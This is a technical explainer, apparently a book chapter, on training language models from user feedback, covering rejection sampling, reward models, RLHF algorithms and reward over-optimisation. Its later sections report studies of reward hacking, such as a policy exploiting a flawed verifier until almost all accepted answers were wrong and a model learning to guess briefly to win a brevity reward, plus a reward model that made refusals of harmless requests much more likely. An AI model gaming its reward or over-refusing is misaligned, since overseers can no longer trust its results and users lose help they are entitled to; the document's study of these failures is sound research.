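The trained models mostly picked up their teachers' style. Over 80 test turns, Qwen used bold text 741 times and the model trained on its answers used it 808 times, while Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Skills carried over much less reliably. When one teacher outperformed the other on a benchmark, its student outperformed the other student only half the time, no more often than chance. Since model judges score thorough, well-organised answers higher, part of the AlpacaEval gain probably reflects presentation.

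A user's complaint might help the stronger model write a better answer to train on. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini answer WildChat prompts again, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt, the original answer and the user's complaint. They trained on 20,000 conversations in each case. These are the scores for Vicuna-7B on MT-Bench and on WildBench, which has longer questions from real users.

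| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random prompts, new answers | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Prompts that led to complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same prompts, answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on the short questions in MT-Bench, but a worse result than no training on the long questions in WildBench. A second model, Mistral-7B, also did best on MT-Bench with the complaint, but its WildBench score was 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it.

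Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows WildBench's requests less closely because those requests are already explicit. For example, a model trained to answer the tenant's first request with a curt email may start leaving out details that other people wanted in their emails.

### Rejection sampling

A company whose own model is already among the best has no stronger model to copy. It can instead have the model answer each prompt several times and train on the best attempt. This is rejection sampling, which Lambert calls one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. With a threshold added, it works like this:

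1. Take a prompt *x* from the log and generate *N* responses, y₁ … y_N, from the current model.
2. Give each response a score *r*, usually with a reward model.
3. Find the response with the highest score. Keep it if the score is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise drop the prompt.
4. When all the prompts are done, train the model from step 1 on the kept responses, using the SFT loss.

Suppose the context consists of the tenant's request, draft A and the complaint, *N* is 4, and τ is 0.6. The scores are invented.

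| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Short, no apology | 0.81 |
| Short, opens with an apology | 0.34 |
| Long, no apology | 0.52 |
| Short, no apology, threatens to withhold rent | 0.67 |

The first candidate becomes a training example. If τ were 0.9, the prompt would contribute no training examples. Some developers might lower τ to 0.6 to get more data, but then the model would also be trained on a candidate that threatens the landlord.

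Another option is to select the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the top five overall include two responses to one prompt and none to another. This method raises the average score of the training set but gives more weight to prompts the model already handles well.

Four candidates per prompt is a low number, and Lambert reports that successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one is good. If 5% of the model's responses to a prompt are good, the chance of getting at least one good response in *N* is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% for four responses and 79% for 30. But a larger *N* also makes it more likely that the scorer will give a high score to a bad response.

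To check whether the scores help, Lambert suggests training a second model on responses picked at random from the same candidates. If the model trained on the top-scoring responses doesn't outperform the second model, the scores aren't helping.

The candidate answers can come from a model other than the one being trained. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA took general prompts, some of them from real users, sampled several answers to each from DeepSeek-R1, and used a reward model to select among them. This provides filtered answers from a stronger model, but they are off-policy.

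### The limits of imitating good responses

A short calculation shows how much selection can achieve. Let π_old be the model that wrote the responses, let *a*(x, y) be the chance that the selector (a user's thumb, say) accepts response *y*, and let *A*(x) be the average acceptance rate for the prompt. With unlimited data, SFT on the accepted responses moves the model towards

q(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × a(x, y) / A(x)

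Since *a* can't exceed 1, no response becomes more than 1/*A*(x) times as probable as it was. If users like 80% of the answers to some kind of request, training on the liked ones makes any given answer at most 1.25 times as probable, and an answer the old model would never write still has zero probability. Keeping the best of *N* responses without a threshold makes a response at most *N* times as probable. These limits apply to one prompt in one round. What the model learns from one prompt can carry over to others, and a developer can repeat the process with the improved model. Still, the limits help explain why training on Don-Yehiya and colleagues' praised conversations was only a few points better than training on random ones.

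*a*(x, y) reflects everything that affects acceptance, including things unrelated to quality. If voters prefer text that appears gradually on screen, as they did on compar:IA, training favours whichever responses the site showed that way. Model judges can also be biased. The Olmo team found that theirs tended to favour longer answers, and such a judge might have picked the long landlord email.

Selection also changes the mix of prompts, because those with a high acceptance rate supply more of the training set. Prompts on which the model always fails supply nothing, although the model most needs to improve on them.

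SFT also doesn't use rejected responses. If a user rejects draft A and accepts draft B, the loss includes only draft B, so the model doesn't learn that draft A was a mistake.

Further SFT on a stronger model's answers can make a model worse, as an experiment in *Olmo 3* shows. The team started with a 7-billion-weight model that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks and trained it on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. The smaller model's score fell on every benchmark, and its average dropped to 64.5. The team suspects that the model had already been trained on better examples. They then paired each Qwen3 32B answer with a poor one from Qwen3 0.6B and used direct preference optimisation to train the same starting model to favour the Qwen3 32B answer. Its average rose to 72.9.

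## Training reward models on user signals

Rejection sampling needs a score for every candidate response, but users have not seen most of the candidates. A reward model supplies those scores by generalising from responses that people have judged. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its final layer, which produces the token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number, *r*(x, y), for the whole response.

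### Learning from pairs and from single signals

The standard method for preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set out, it gives the chance that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* as

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / [exp r(a) + exp r(b)] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose a half-trained reward model gives draft B of the landlord email a score of 1.2 and draft A a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that the user prefers B, so the loss is 0.37 if the user did prefer B. It would be 1.17 if the user had preferred A.

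The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the model added 10 to every email's score but not to any recipe's, the loss would not change. The scores can therefore rank answers to one prompt, but they aren't reliable for judging whether one user got a better answer than another who made a different request.

Product logs contain few pairs and many single responses that either did or didn't receive some signal, such as a thumbs-up. A binary classifier predicts the probability *p* that a response will receive the signal. With *s* = 1 if the signal came and 0 if it didn't, the loss is

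−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

If the classifier predicts a 60% chance that draft B will get a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.51 when it gets one and 0.92 when it doesn't.

Pairs have an advantage because both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the label. A classifier trained on separate conversations can lower its loss by learning which kinds of conversation attract clicks, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. To measure this effect, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. On new pairs, a classifier trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the intact pairs, but the gap became marginal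 beyond 100,000 examples.

So the choice of loss matters less than one might expect. But every response in that experiment had a label, and positive and negative labels were about equally common. In a product, some responses have no label, and the positive and negative labels are not balanced.

### Rare signals

Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Because hearts are so rare, when Meta trained a classifier to predict them, it raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to one in ten. This gives the classifier far more positive examples for the same amount of computing, but its output then overstates how likely a user is to give a heart.

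The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of one in a thousand gives odds of 1/999, and one in ten gives odds of 1/9, which is 111 times as high. A classifier trained on the rebalanced data overstates the odds for every response by that factor. Dividing its predicted odds by 111 corrects them for real traffic.

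| Predicted after rebalancing | Predicted odds | Odds in real traffic | Probability in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the rows, so a developer who only wants the best of several candidates can skip it. Without it, though, a developer who keeps every response with at least a 50% predicted chance of a heart would keep responses that more than 99% of users might leave unmarked.

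Comparing uncorrected averages is riskier than comparing uncorrected single scores. Suppose the classifier gives two responses from one version of a model 50% each, and gives two from another version 90% and 5%. The first version has the higher average, 50% against 47.5%. After the correction, the first version averages 0.9% and the second 3.8%, so a company that compared uncorrected averages would release the wrong version.

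Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested the same practice on real medical data in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They trained models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data in which 19% of tumours were. Balancing the two classes left the models' ability to rank patients almost unchanged, but made the predicted risks much too high. The average error in the log-odds was between 1.3 and 1.5, close to the 1.44 that the calculation above gives. To correct this error, they tested refitting the model's constant term on the original data in simulations. They also found that balancing by discarding common cases often made the ranking slightly worse, especially when the outcome was rare.

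### Missing feedback

In these calculations, *p* is the probability of a signal, but a developer usually wants to know whether the user liked the response. When a log records only positive signals, an unmarked example is either a true negative or a positive that nobody marked. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the general problem of learning from such data.

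Let *g* be the probability that a user likes a response, and let *e*, the propensity, be the probability that a user who likes it leaves a signal. The probability of a signal is then *g* × *e*. If *e* is the same for every response, a classifier that treats every unmarked response as disliked still ranks responses correctly, and dividing its output by *e* gives *g*.

The ranking can fail when propensities are unequal. Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and 30% of those copy it, while 90% like a reply in a casual chat and 5% of those copy it. The logged copying rates are 18% and 4.5%, so the classifier scores the less popular response higher. This does little harm if the propensity depends only on the prompt and the developer only compares answers to the same prompt, but it does more if the response itself affects the propensity. For example, people may copy a neat table more often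 than an equally good paragraph.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives an exact correction for cases where the developer knows the propensities. If one in four satisfied users copies a certain kind of answer, each copied answer represents four that users liked, three of which are among the unmarked examples. The correction therefore counts each copied answer as four positives and minus three negatives, which cancels the three liked answers wrongly recorded as negatives.

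Developers rarely know the propensities. A copying rate of 4.5% could mean that 90% of users liked the answer and 5% of those copied it, or that 5% liked it and 90% of those copied it. Bekker and colleagues show that distinguishing such cases requires a further assumption, and they assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the preference does. In a chat log, for instance, the propensity might depend on the type of request but not on the wording of the answer.

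### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method meant to estimate preference and propensity together. It assigns each response to one of four groups. "Active" means the user would copy the response if they liked it.

| Group | User likes the response | User is active | Log shows a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
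| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no |

Two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate the probability *p* that the user likes the response and the probability *t* that the user is active. A copied response must belong to the first group. For an uncopied response, the probability that the user liked it anyway is, apart from a small constant added for stability,

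q = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

If a user doesn't copy a response with *p* = 0.6, *q* depends on *t*. For a factual question, where users tend to copy answers they like and *t* is 0.8, *q* is 0.23, so the missing copy is fairly strong evidence of dislike. In a casual chat, where *t* is 0.05, *q* is 0.59, so the missing copy is almost no evidence of dislike.

The preference network then trains on the binary loss with *q* in place of the label:

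−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

For copied responses, *q* is 1. The propensity network has a matching loss whose target is the probability that the user was active. Training alternates between computing the group probabilities from the current estimates and updating both networks with those probabilities fixed.

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they knew what every user thought. To prove this, they assume that a copy always means approval, and that liking a response and being active are independent for any given prompt and response. They also assume that the estimated group probabilities are correct, which is a strong assumption because a developer with the correct probabilities would already have the correct *p*.

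Bekker and colleagues analysed a loss of nearly the same form in 2018 and advised against relying on it. They found that the loss becomes biased when the model's own predictions fill in the missing labels, and that a model that predicts users like everything achieves a loss of zero. This is possible because the formula for *q* gives 1 for every uncopied response when *p* is 1, and the propensity network can then attribute all the missing copies to passive users. The theorem doesn't establish whether ImplicitRM avoids this solution, which depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

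The experimental results are good, but none of the data came from real users copying responses. Wang and colleagues took three datasets in which every response already had a rating, split the ratings into "liked" and "disliked" at the median, and hid some of the "liked" labels. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained (R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

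| Dataset | Unmarked treated as disliked | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gap between the first and last columns was largest when the simulation hid most of the positive labels, and in products most of these labels are usually missing. On UltraFeedback, the gap was about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses kept their label and 0.10 when 90% did.

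But the simulation doesn't test how well ImplicitRM handles unequal propensities, which is supposed to set it apart from other methods. Wang and colleagues describe removing labels from liked responses at random, so every liked response had the same propensity. Under that condition the simple classifier should still rank responses correctly, but its R² is lower because its probabilities are all too low. Comparing ImplicitRM with methods that already correct for missing labels is more informative, and its lead over them is three to five points.

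Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, one of the models responded safely 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM and 84% when trained with the simple classifier. The hidden labels here were ratings of how harmful each response was. A real copy button would give different labels, since someone who asks for help with malware and gets it is likely to copy the answer.

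### WildReward

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses people's follow-up messages instead of silent signals. An open model from OpenAI classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. To get more information from such messages, the paper defines five levels of satisfaction: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The classifier labels a message neutral unless there is strong evidence for another level, and training excludes the neutral examples.

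Two further steps change some of the labels. The first relabels a neutral message as positive if it closely resembles a positive message from the same user within two turns, on the theory that a user who is happy before or after was probably happy at that point too. This added about 12,310 examples to the positive set, an increase of 29%. The researchers checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the theory. The second step corrects labels where users complained because the model had rightly refused a request, and it changed only about 572 of them.

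The result is 186,000 labelled responses. Users rarely give explicit praise, so most of the positive labels must depend on the assumption that a relevant follow-up question is a sign of a good response. That is plausible when a user is exploring a topic, but people also ask follow-up questions because the first answer was incomplete.

The remaining four levels have an order, from 1 for rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and WildReward's loss uses it. The model outputs three probabilities: that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each has its own binary loss, and training minimises the sum. The score for a response is

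R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the user asked an engaged follow-up question, which is level 3, the three losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 0.11. A score of 2.6 means the same thing for an email as for a recipe, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

Peng and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter WildReward model with eight reward models that were mostly trained on large sets of preference pairs. WildReward scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a general test of picking the better of two responses, while all but one of the others scored between 89% and 95%. It scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, with 69.7% against the runner-up's 62.8%. The researchers suggest that real users complain about long, polished answers that are wrong. If so, those complaints could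 help correct model judges' tendency to favor length and formatting.

The 572 corrected refusals are only 0.3% of the data, but they raised a smaller WildReward model's accuracy at preferring refusals of harmful requests from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop that Peng and colleagues don't discuss. A few hundred labels moved the model from favoring refusals too little to favoring them too much, so a developer can't judge label quality here by the overall error rate.

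Peng and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. The dataset with more users gave a better reward model at every size they tried. WildReward was also much better than the other models at predicting whether users in held-out conversations had reacted well or badly, but the labels for that test came from the same pipeline that labelled its training data.

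The researchers also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B. They had Llama write eight responses per prompt and trained it to favour the response with the highest WildReward score over the one with the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When Llama wrote all the responses before training began, so that they gradually became off-policy, WildReward raised the average only to 58.6.

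### Mouse movements and gaze

All these reward models judge a response from its text and the conversation before it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* suggests that this may leave out much of what determines a user's choice. The researchers had crowdworkers ask two models about unfamiliar topics, and recorded the workers' mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second as they read the answers side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training on the data, reached 53%.

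Adding features such as how far down each answer the person read, and for how long, raised accuracy to 64%. That figure is probably a little high, because *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports that the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those they then tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

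The low accuracy from text alone may partly reflect the small dataset and the choice of strong models whose answers had no obvious flaws. Still, a behaviour-based model can't replace a text-based one, because it can only score responses that someone has already read. When the researchers trained eight small language models on labels predicted from mouse movements and answer lengths, a model judge rated their answers 0.35 points higher on a 10-point scale than before. Labels predicted from text gave a gain of 0.12. Adding gaze to the mouse and length data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 0.35.

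### What one reward learns from users who disagree

Text may also predict choices poorly because two people can read the same two answers and prefer different ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Suppose each person always chooses their favourite. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best when the direct answer's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The difference would be the same for a group of identical people who each chose the direct answer 60% of the time, so the scores don't show that people in the first group have different preferences.

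If a developer then generates both kinds of answer and keeps the higher-scoring one, the direct answer wins every time, so a 60/40 split among users becomes a 100/0 split in the training data. The 40% always get the answer they didn't want. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise. The problem grows with the number of traits. If users split 60/40 on directness, formality and level of detail, independently of each other, only 22% of them are in the majority on all three.

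The size of the minority's loss has little effect on which option wins. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users gain one unit of benefit from an option and 30% lose more than that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with a mild preference choose somewhat erratically, so the first group picks the option only 73% of the time, but that alone gives it 51% of all votes. The option wins whether the others lose 3 units or 300, although users are worse off on average in both cases.

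Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such a loss. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Most customers get slightly better answers, but the students who need the grants may never hear about them. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

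Pooling does less damage where users agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tested this in a simulation where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the other users. The pooled reward still favoured safe behaviour, which everyone wanted, but gave too much weight to the majority's other preferences.

Each remedy needs something the pooled votes don't contain. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's data and then trains a copy further on each minority group's data, which requires knowing each user's group. Aouad and colleagues change the loss so that it counts only which option wins each comparison. In a simulation, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from 12% to 8%, but the method assumes that users' differences are symmetrical around the average. A reward model trained this way would still pick the majority's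 option in the 70/30 example. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of possible disagreement. A reward model that also takes a user's history as input could score the same answer differently for different people.

### What the landlord record supplies

The methods take different things from the tenant's conversation, and each misses something.

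| Method | What it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | B over A; the edited draft *y′* over B | the user never chose between two drafts side by side |
| Binary classifier on thumbs-up | B with *s* = 1 | the complaint about A, which counts only as a missing thumbs-up |
| ImplicitRM | whether the user copied each draft | the complaint, and the sentence deleted from B |
| WildReward | A at level 2, error correction | everything about B, because no message follows it |

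The context recorded with the two drafts determines which users the label affects. If the developer records B as better than A for the original request, *x*₁, the pair counts in favour of curt emails, and the reward model is trained on it alongside pairs from tenants who would rather sound polite. If the developer uses *x*₂, which includes "Shorter, and don't apologise", the input states the user's taste, so the label doesn't conflict with the preferences of people who want a polite email. But the reward model then learns only that a draft should follow instructions the user has already given.

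## Reinforcement learning against a user-trained reward model

Rejection sampling uses a reward model's scores only to pick texts to imitate, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses them to make worse responses less probable. RLHF's weakness is that the language model can be updated thousands of times using the reward model's scores without users judging any of the new responses.

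### The objective

The aim is a high average reward without straying too far from the reference model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the standard objective, which amounts to

J(π) = average of { r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] }

where the responses *y* come from the current policy. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Suppose the reward model gives a landlord email 0.8, and training has made that email twelve times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.25 and the email is worth 0.55. An email that scores 0.6 and has kept its original probability is worth more.

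A short formula gives the policy that maximises J, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the results need rescaling so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.3 more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e³, or about 20. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 400. One round of imitating responses that most users like changes their probabilities far less, so reinforcement learning can improve or damage a model far more. However, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

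### One update

Training approaches that ideal policy in small steps, each of which works as follows.

1. The current policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the KL penalty.
3. The software subtracts the score it would have expected from this policy on this prompt. The difference is the response's advantage, *A*.
4. It changes the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of *A*.
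5. The changed policy writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 changes the weights in the direction of the policy gradient, which is the average of *A* × ∇ log π(y | x). The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that raises the response's log-probability fastest. Ono and colleagues point out that the sign of *A* matters most. If an error in the reward model flips the sign, the update reinforces a response it should have suppressed.

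The four landlord emails from the rejection-sampling example show how reinforcement learning differs from imitation. Their average score is 0.585. The table leaves out the KL penalty.

| Candidate | Score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no apology | 0.81 | +0.225 | +1.29 |
| Short, opens with an apology | 0.34 | −0.245 | −1.40 |
| Long, no apology | 0.52 | −0.065 | −0.37 |
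| Short, no apology, threatens to withhold rent | 0.67 | +0.085 | +0.49 |

The email that opens with an apology now directly affects the model, which it did not do in supervised fine-tuning. But the threat to withhold rent also becomes more probable, because it scored above this group's average.

### PPO, GRPO and best-of-N training

The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict this score. PPO therefore needs only one response per prompt, but the developer has to train and store another large network.

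PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the policy generated the response. If the limit is 20%, once a token in a good response has become 1.2 times as probable, raising its probability further brings no benefit. This limit is relative to a recent version of the policy, whereas the KL penalty is relative to the fixed reference model.

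Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, uses the group's average score as the expected score, and divides each response's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, as in the last column of the table. When all the responses are about equally good, the division magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so a difference that may be noise produces a full-sized update. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division.

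Best-of-N training needs no advantages. *RAFT*, as summarised in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), has the current policy write several responses to each prompt, then takes one supervised fine-tuning step on the highest-scoring one. It repeats rejection sampling in a loop and keeps the responses on-policy. In the landlord example, training would not reinforce the threat, but the model would also learn nothing directly from the apology.

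### Over-optimisation

A reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. Training favours the responses scored too high, so the errors don't cancel out. In the simplest case, each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated random error. If quality and error vary equally, quality still rises, but only by half as much as the score. Quality falls when the policy starts producing kinds of response that were absent from the reward model's training data and that it scores badly wrong.

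Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Asking people about every version of a policy would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights took their place as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

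- choosing the best of *n* responses: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, after which more selection lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

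Recent experiments show the same pattern, but the amount of damage varies widely. Ono and colleagues trained small models with Dr.GRPO and used a stronger model as the gold judge. On summarisation, a model with 3 billion weights beat human-written references 35.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 89.9% after it. On general instructions, the win rate of a model half that size fell from 37.8% to 26.9%. In the run they examined most closely, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, which is chance.

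Their remedy reduces or reverses the update from any response whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's last layer. This raised the 26.9% to 48.6%. The KL penalty was still needed, because the gold score collapsed when β was very small. The researchers also chose the settings for every method using the gold judge's verdicts, which a company with only its users' clicks wouldn't have.

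In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a model graded medical answers against written criteria, the outside score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was slightly lower by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a much worse case. A flawed checker initially accepted 69.5% of a model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After GRPO training on just 320 sampled responses, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct. The model already produced many wrong answers that passed, so training could exploit the flaw just by making those answers more common.

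More feedback allows more optimisation, but the returns shrink quickly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, generated up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the best gold score that each reward model could reach. This peak grew roughly with √log M, where *M* is the number of comparisons, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. In their theory, the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with log M, so a reward model trained on a few thousand ratings needs a shorter run than one trained on a million.

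The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. This is only partly reassuring for user data, because the added noise was random, whereas users' hearts and thumbs also have consistent biases that collecting more feedback doesn't average out. Collecting fresh feedback on the new policy's responses helps more directly, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round of retraining the reward model helps less than the last.

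### Combining rewards

Developers rarely train on user approval alone. The simplest way to combine it with other goals is a weighted sum. Suppose two replies have these scores.

| | Helpfulness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reply 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of *w*, reply 1 scores 0.8 + 0.2w and reply 2 scores 0.6 + 0.7w. They tie at w = 0.4, and reply 2 wins above that. A small change in *w* across 0.4 reverses which reply the model learns to favor, while a change from 0.1 to 0.3 does not. The threshold also depends on the scales. If the approval scores ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1, *w* would have to exceed 4 for reply 2 to win.

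Giving a reward a low weight may not stop a model from exploiting it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. When trained for correctness alone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 63.4% of problems in at least one of four attempts. With the two rewards weighted equally, it solved 22.0%, because it had learned to guess in about nine tokens. With the weight on brevity cut to 0.1, it solved 21.3%.

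GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains much of this. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two are short. If the reward for brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short responses get 0.1 and the rest get 0. After the division, each short response has an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would with a weight of 0.5. So the easy reward has its full effect on the prompts where the model can't yet get the hard one. User approval may often be the easy reward, since a warm closing line takes less skill than a correct answer.

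Li and colleagues instead gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct. The model then solved 58.1% of problems, with responses 44% shorter than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. A similar rule for the two replies might count approval only if helpfulness is at least 0.7. Reply 2's score would then stay at 0.6, and no weight on approval could raise it above Reply 1's.

RedNote, a Chinese social platform, uses a softer gate for its AI search. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) multiply a score for basic requirements, such as factual grounding, by a weighted average of other qualities, such as conciseness. A near-zero score on a basic requirement shrinks the whole reward. This works because most of those requirements are close to pass-or-fail. With multiplication, reply 1 would still score lower than reply 2, at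 0.16 against 0.42. In live tests the new model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% compared with RedNote's previous system, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

### Meta's experiment with love reactions

Han and colleagues tested a user-approval reward on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, and called the method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF). They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they checked which reactions on a person's first day were associated with still using the assistant in days 8 to 14. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A similar rise in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that earning more hearts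 keeps users, because people who enjoy chatting may both give hearts and come back.

The team trained its heart classifier, P[Love], on a rebalanced set of a million responses. The classifier was built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and its input included up to ten turns of conversation before each response. It scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting conversations that attract hearts.

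A second test avoids this problem. The researchers had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even so, a score this informative could help a company spot a bad release. None of the ten versions had been trained on P[Love], so the test couldn't show whether the score would stay reliable once a policy was optimised for it.

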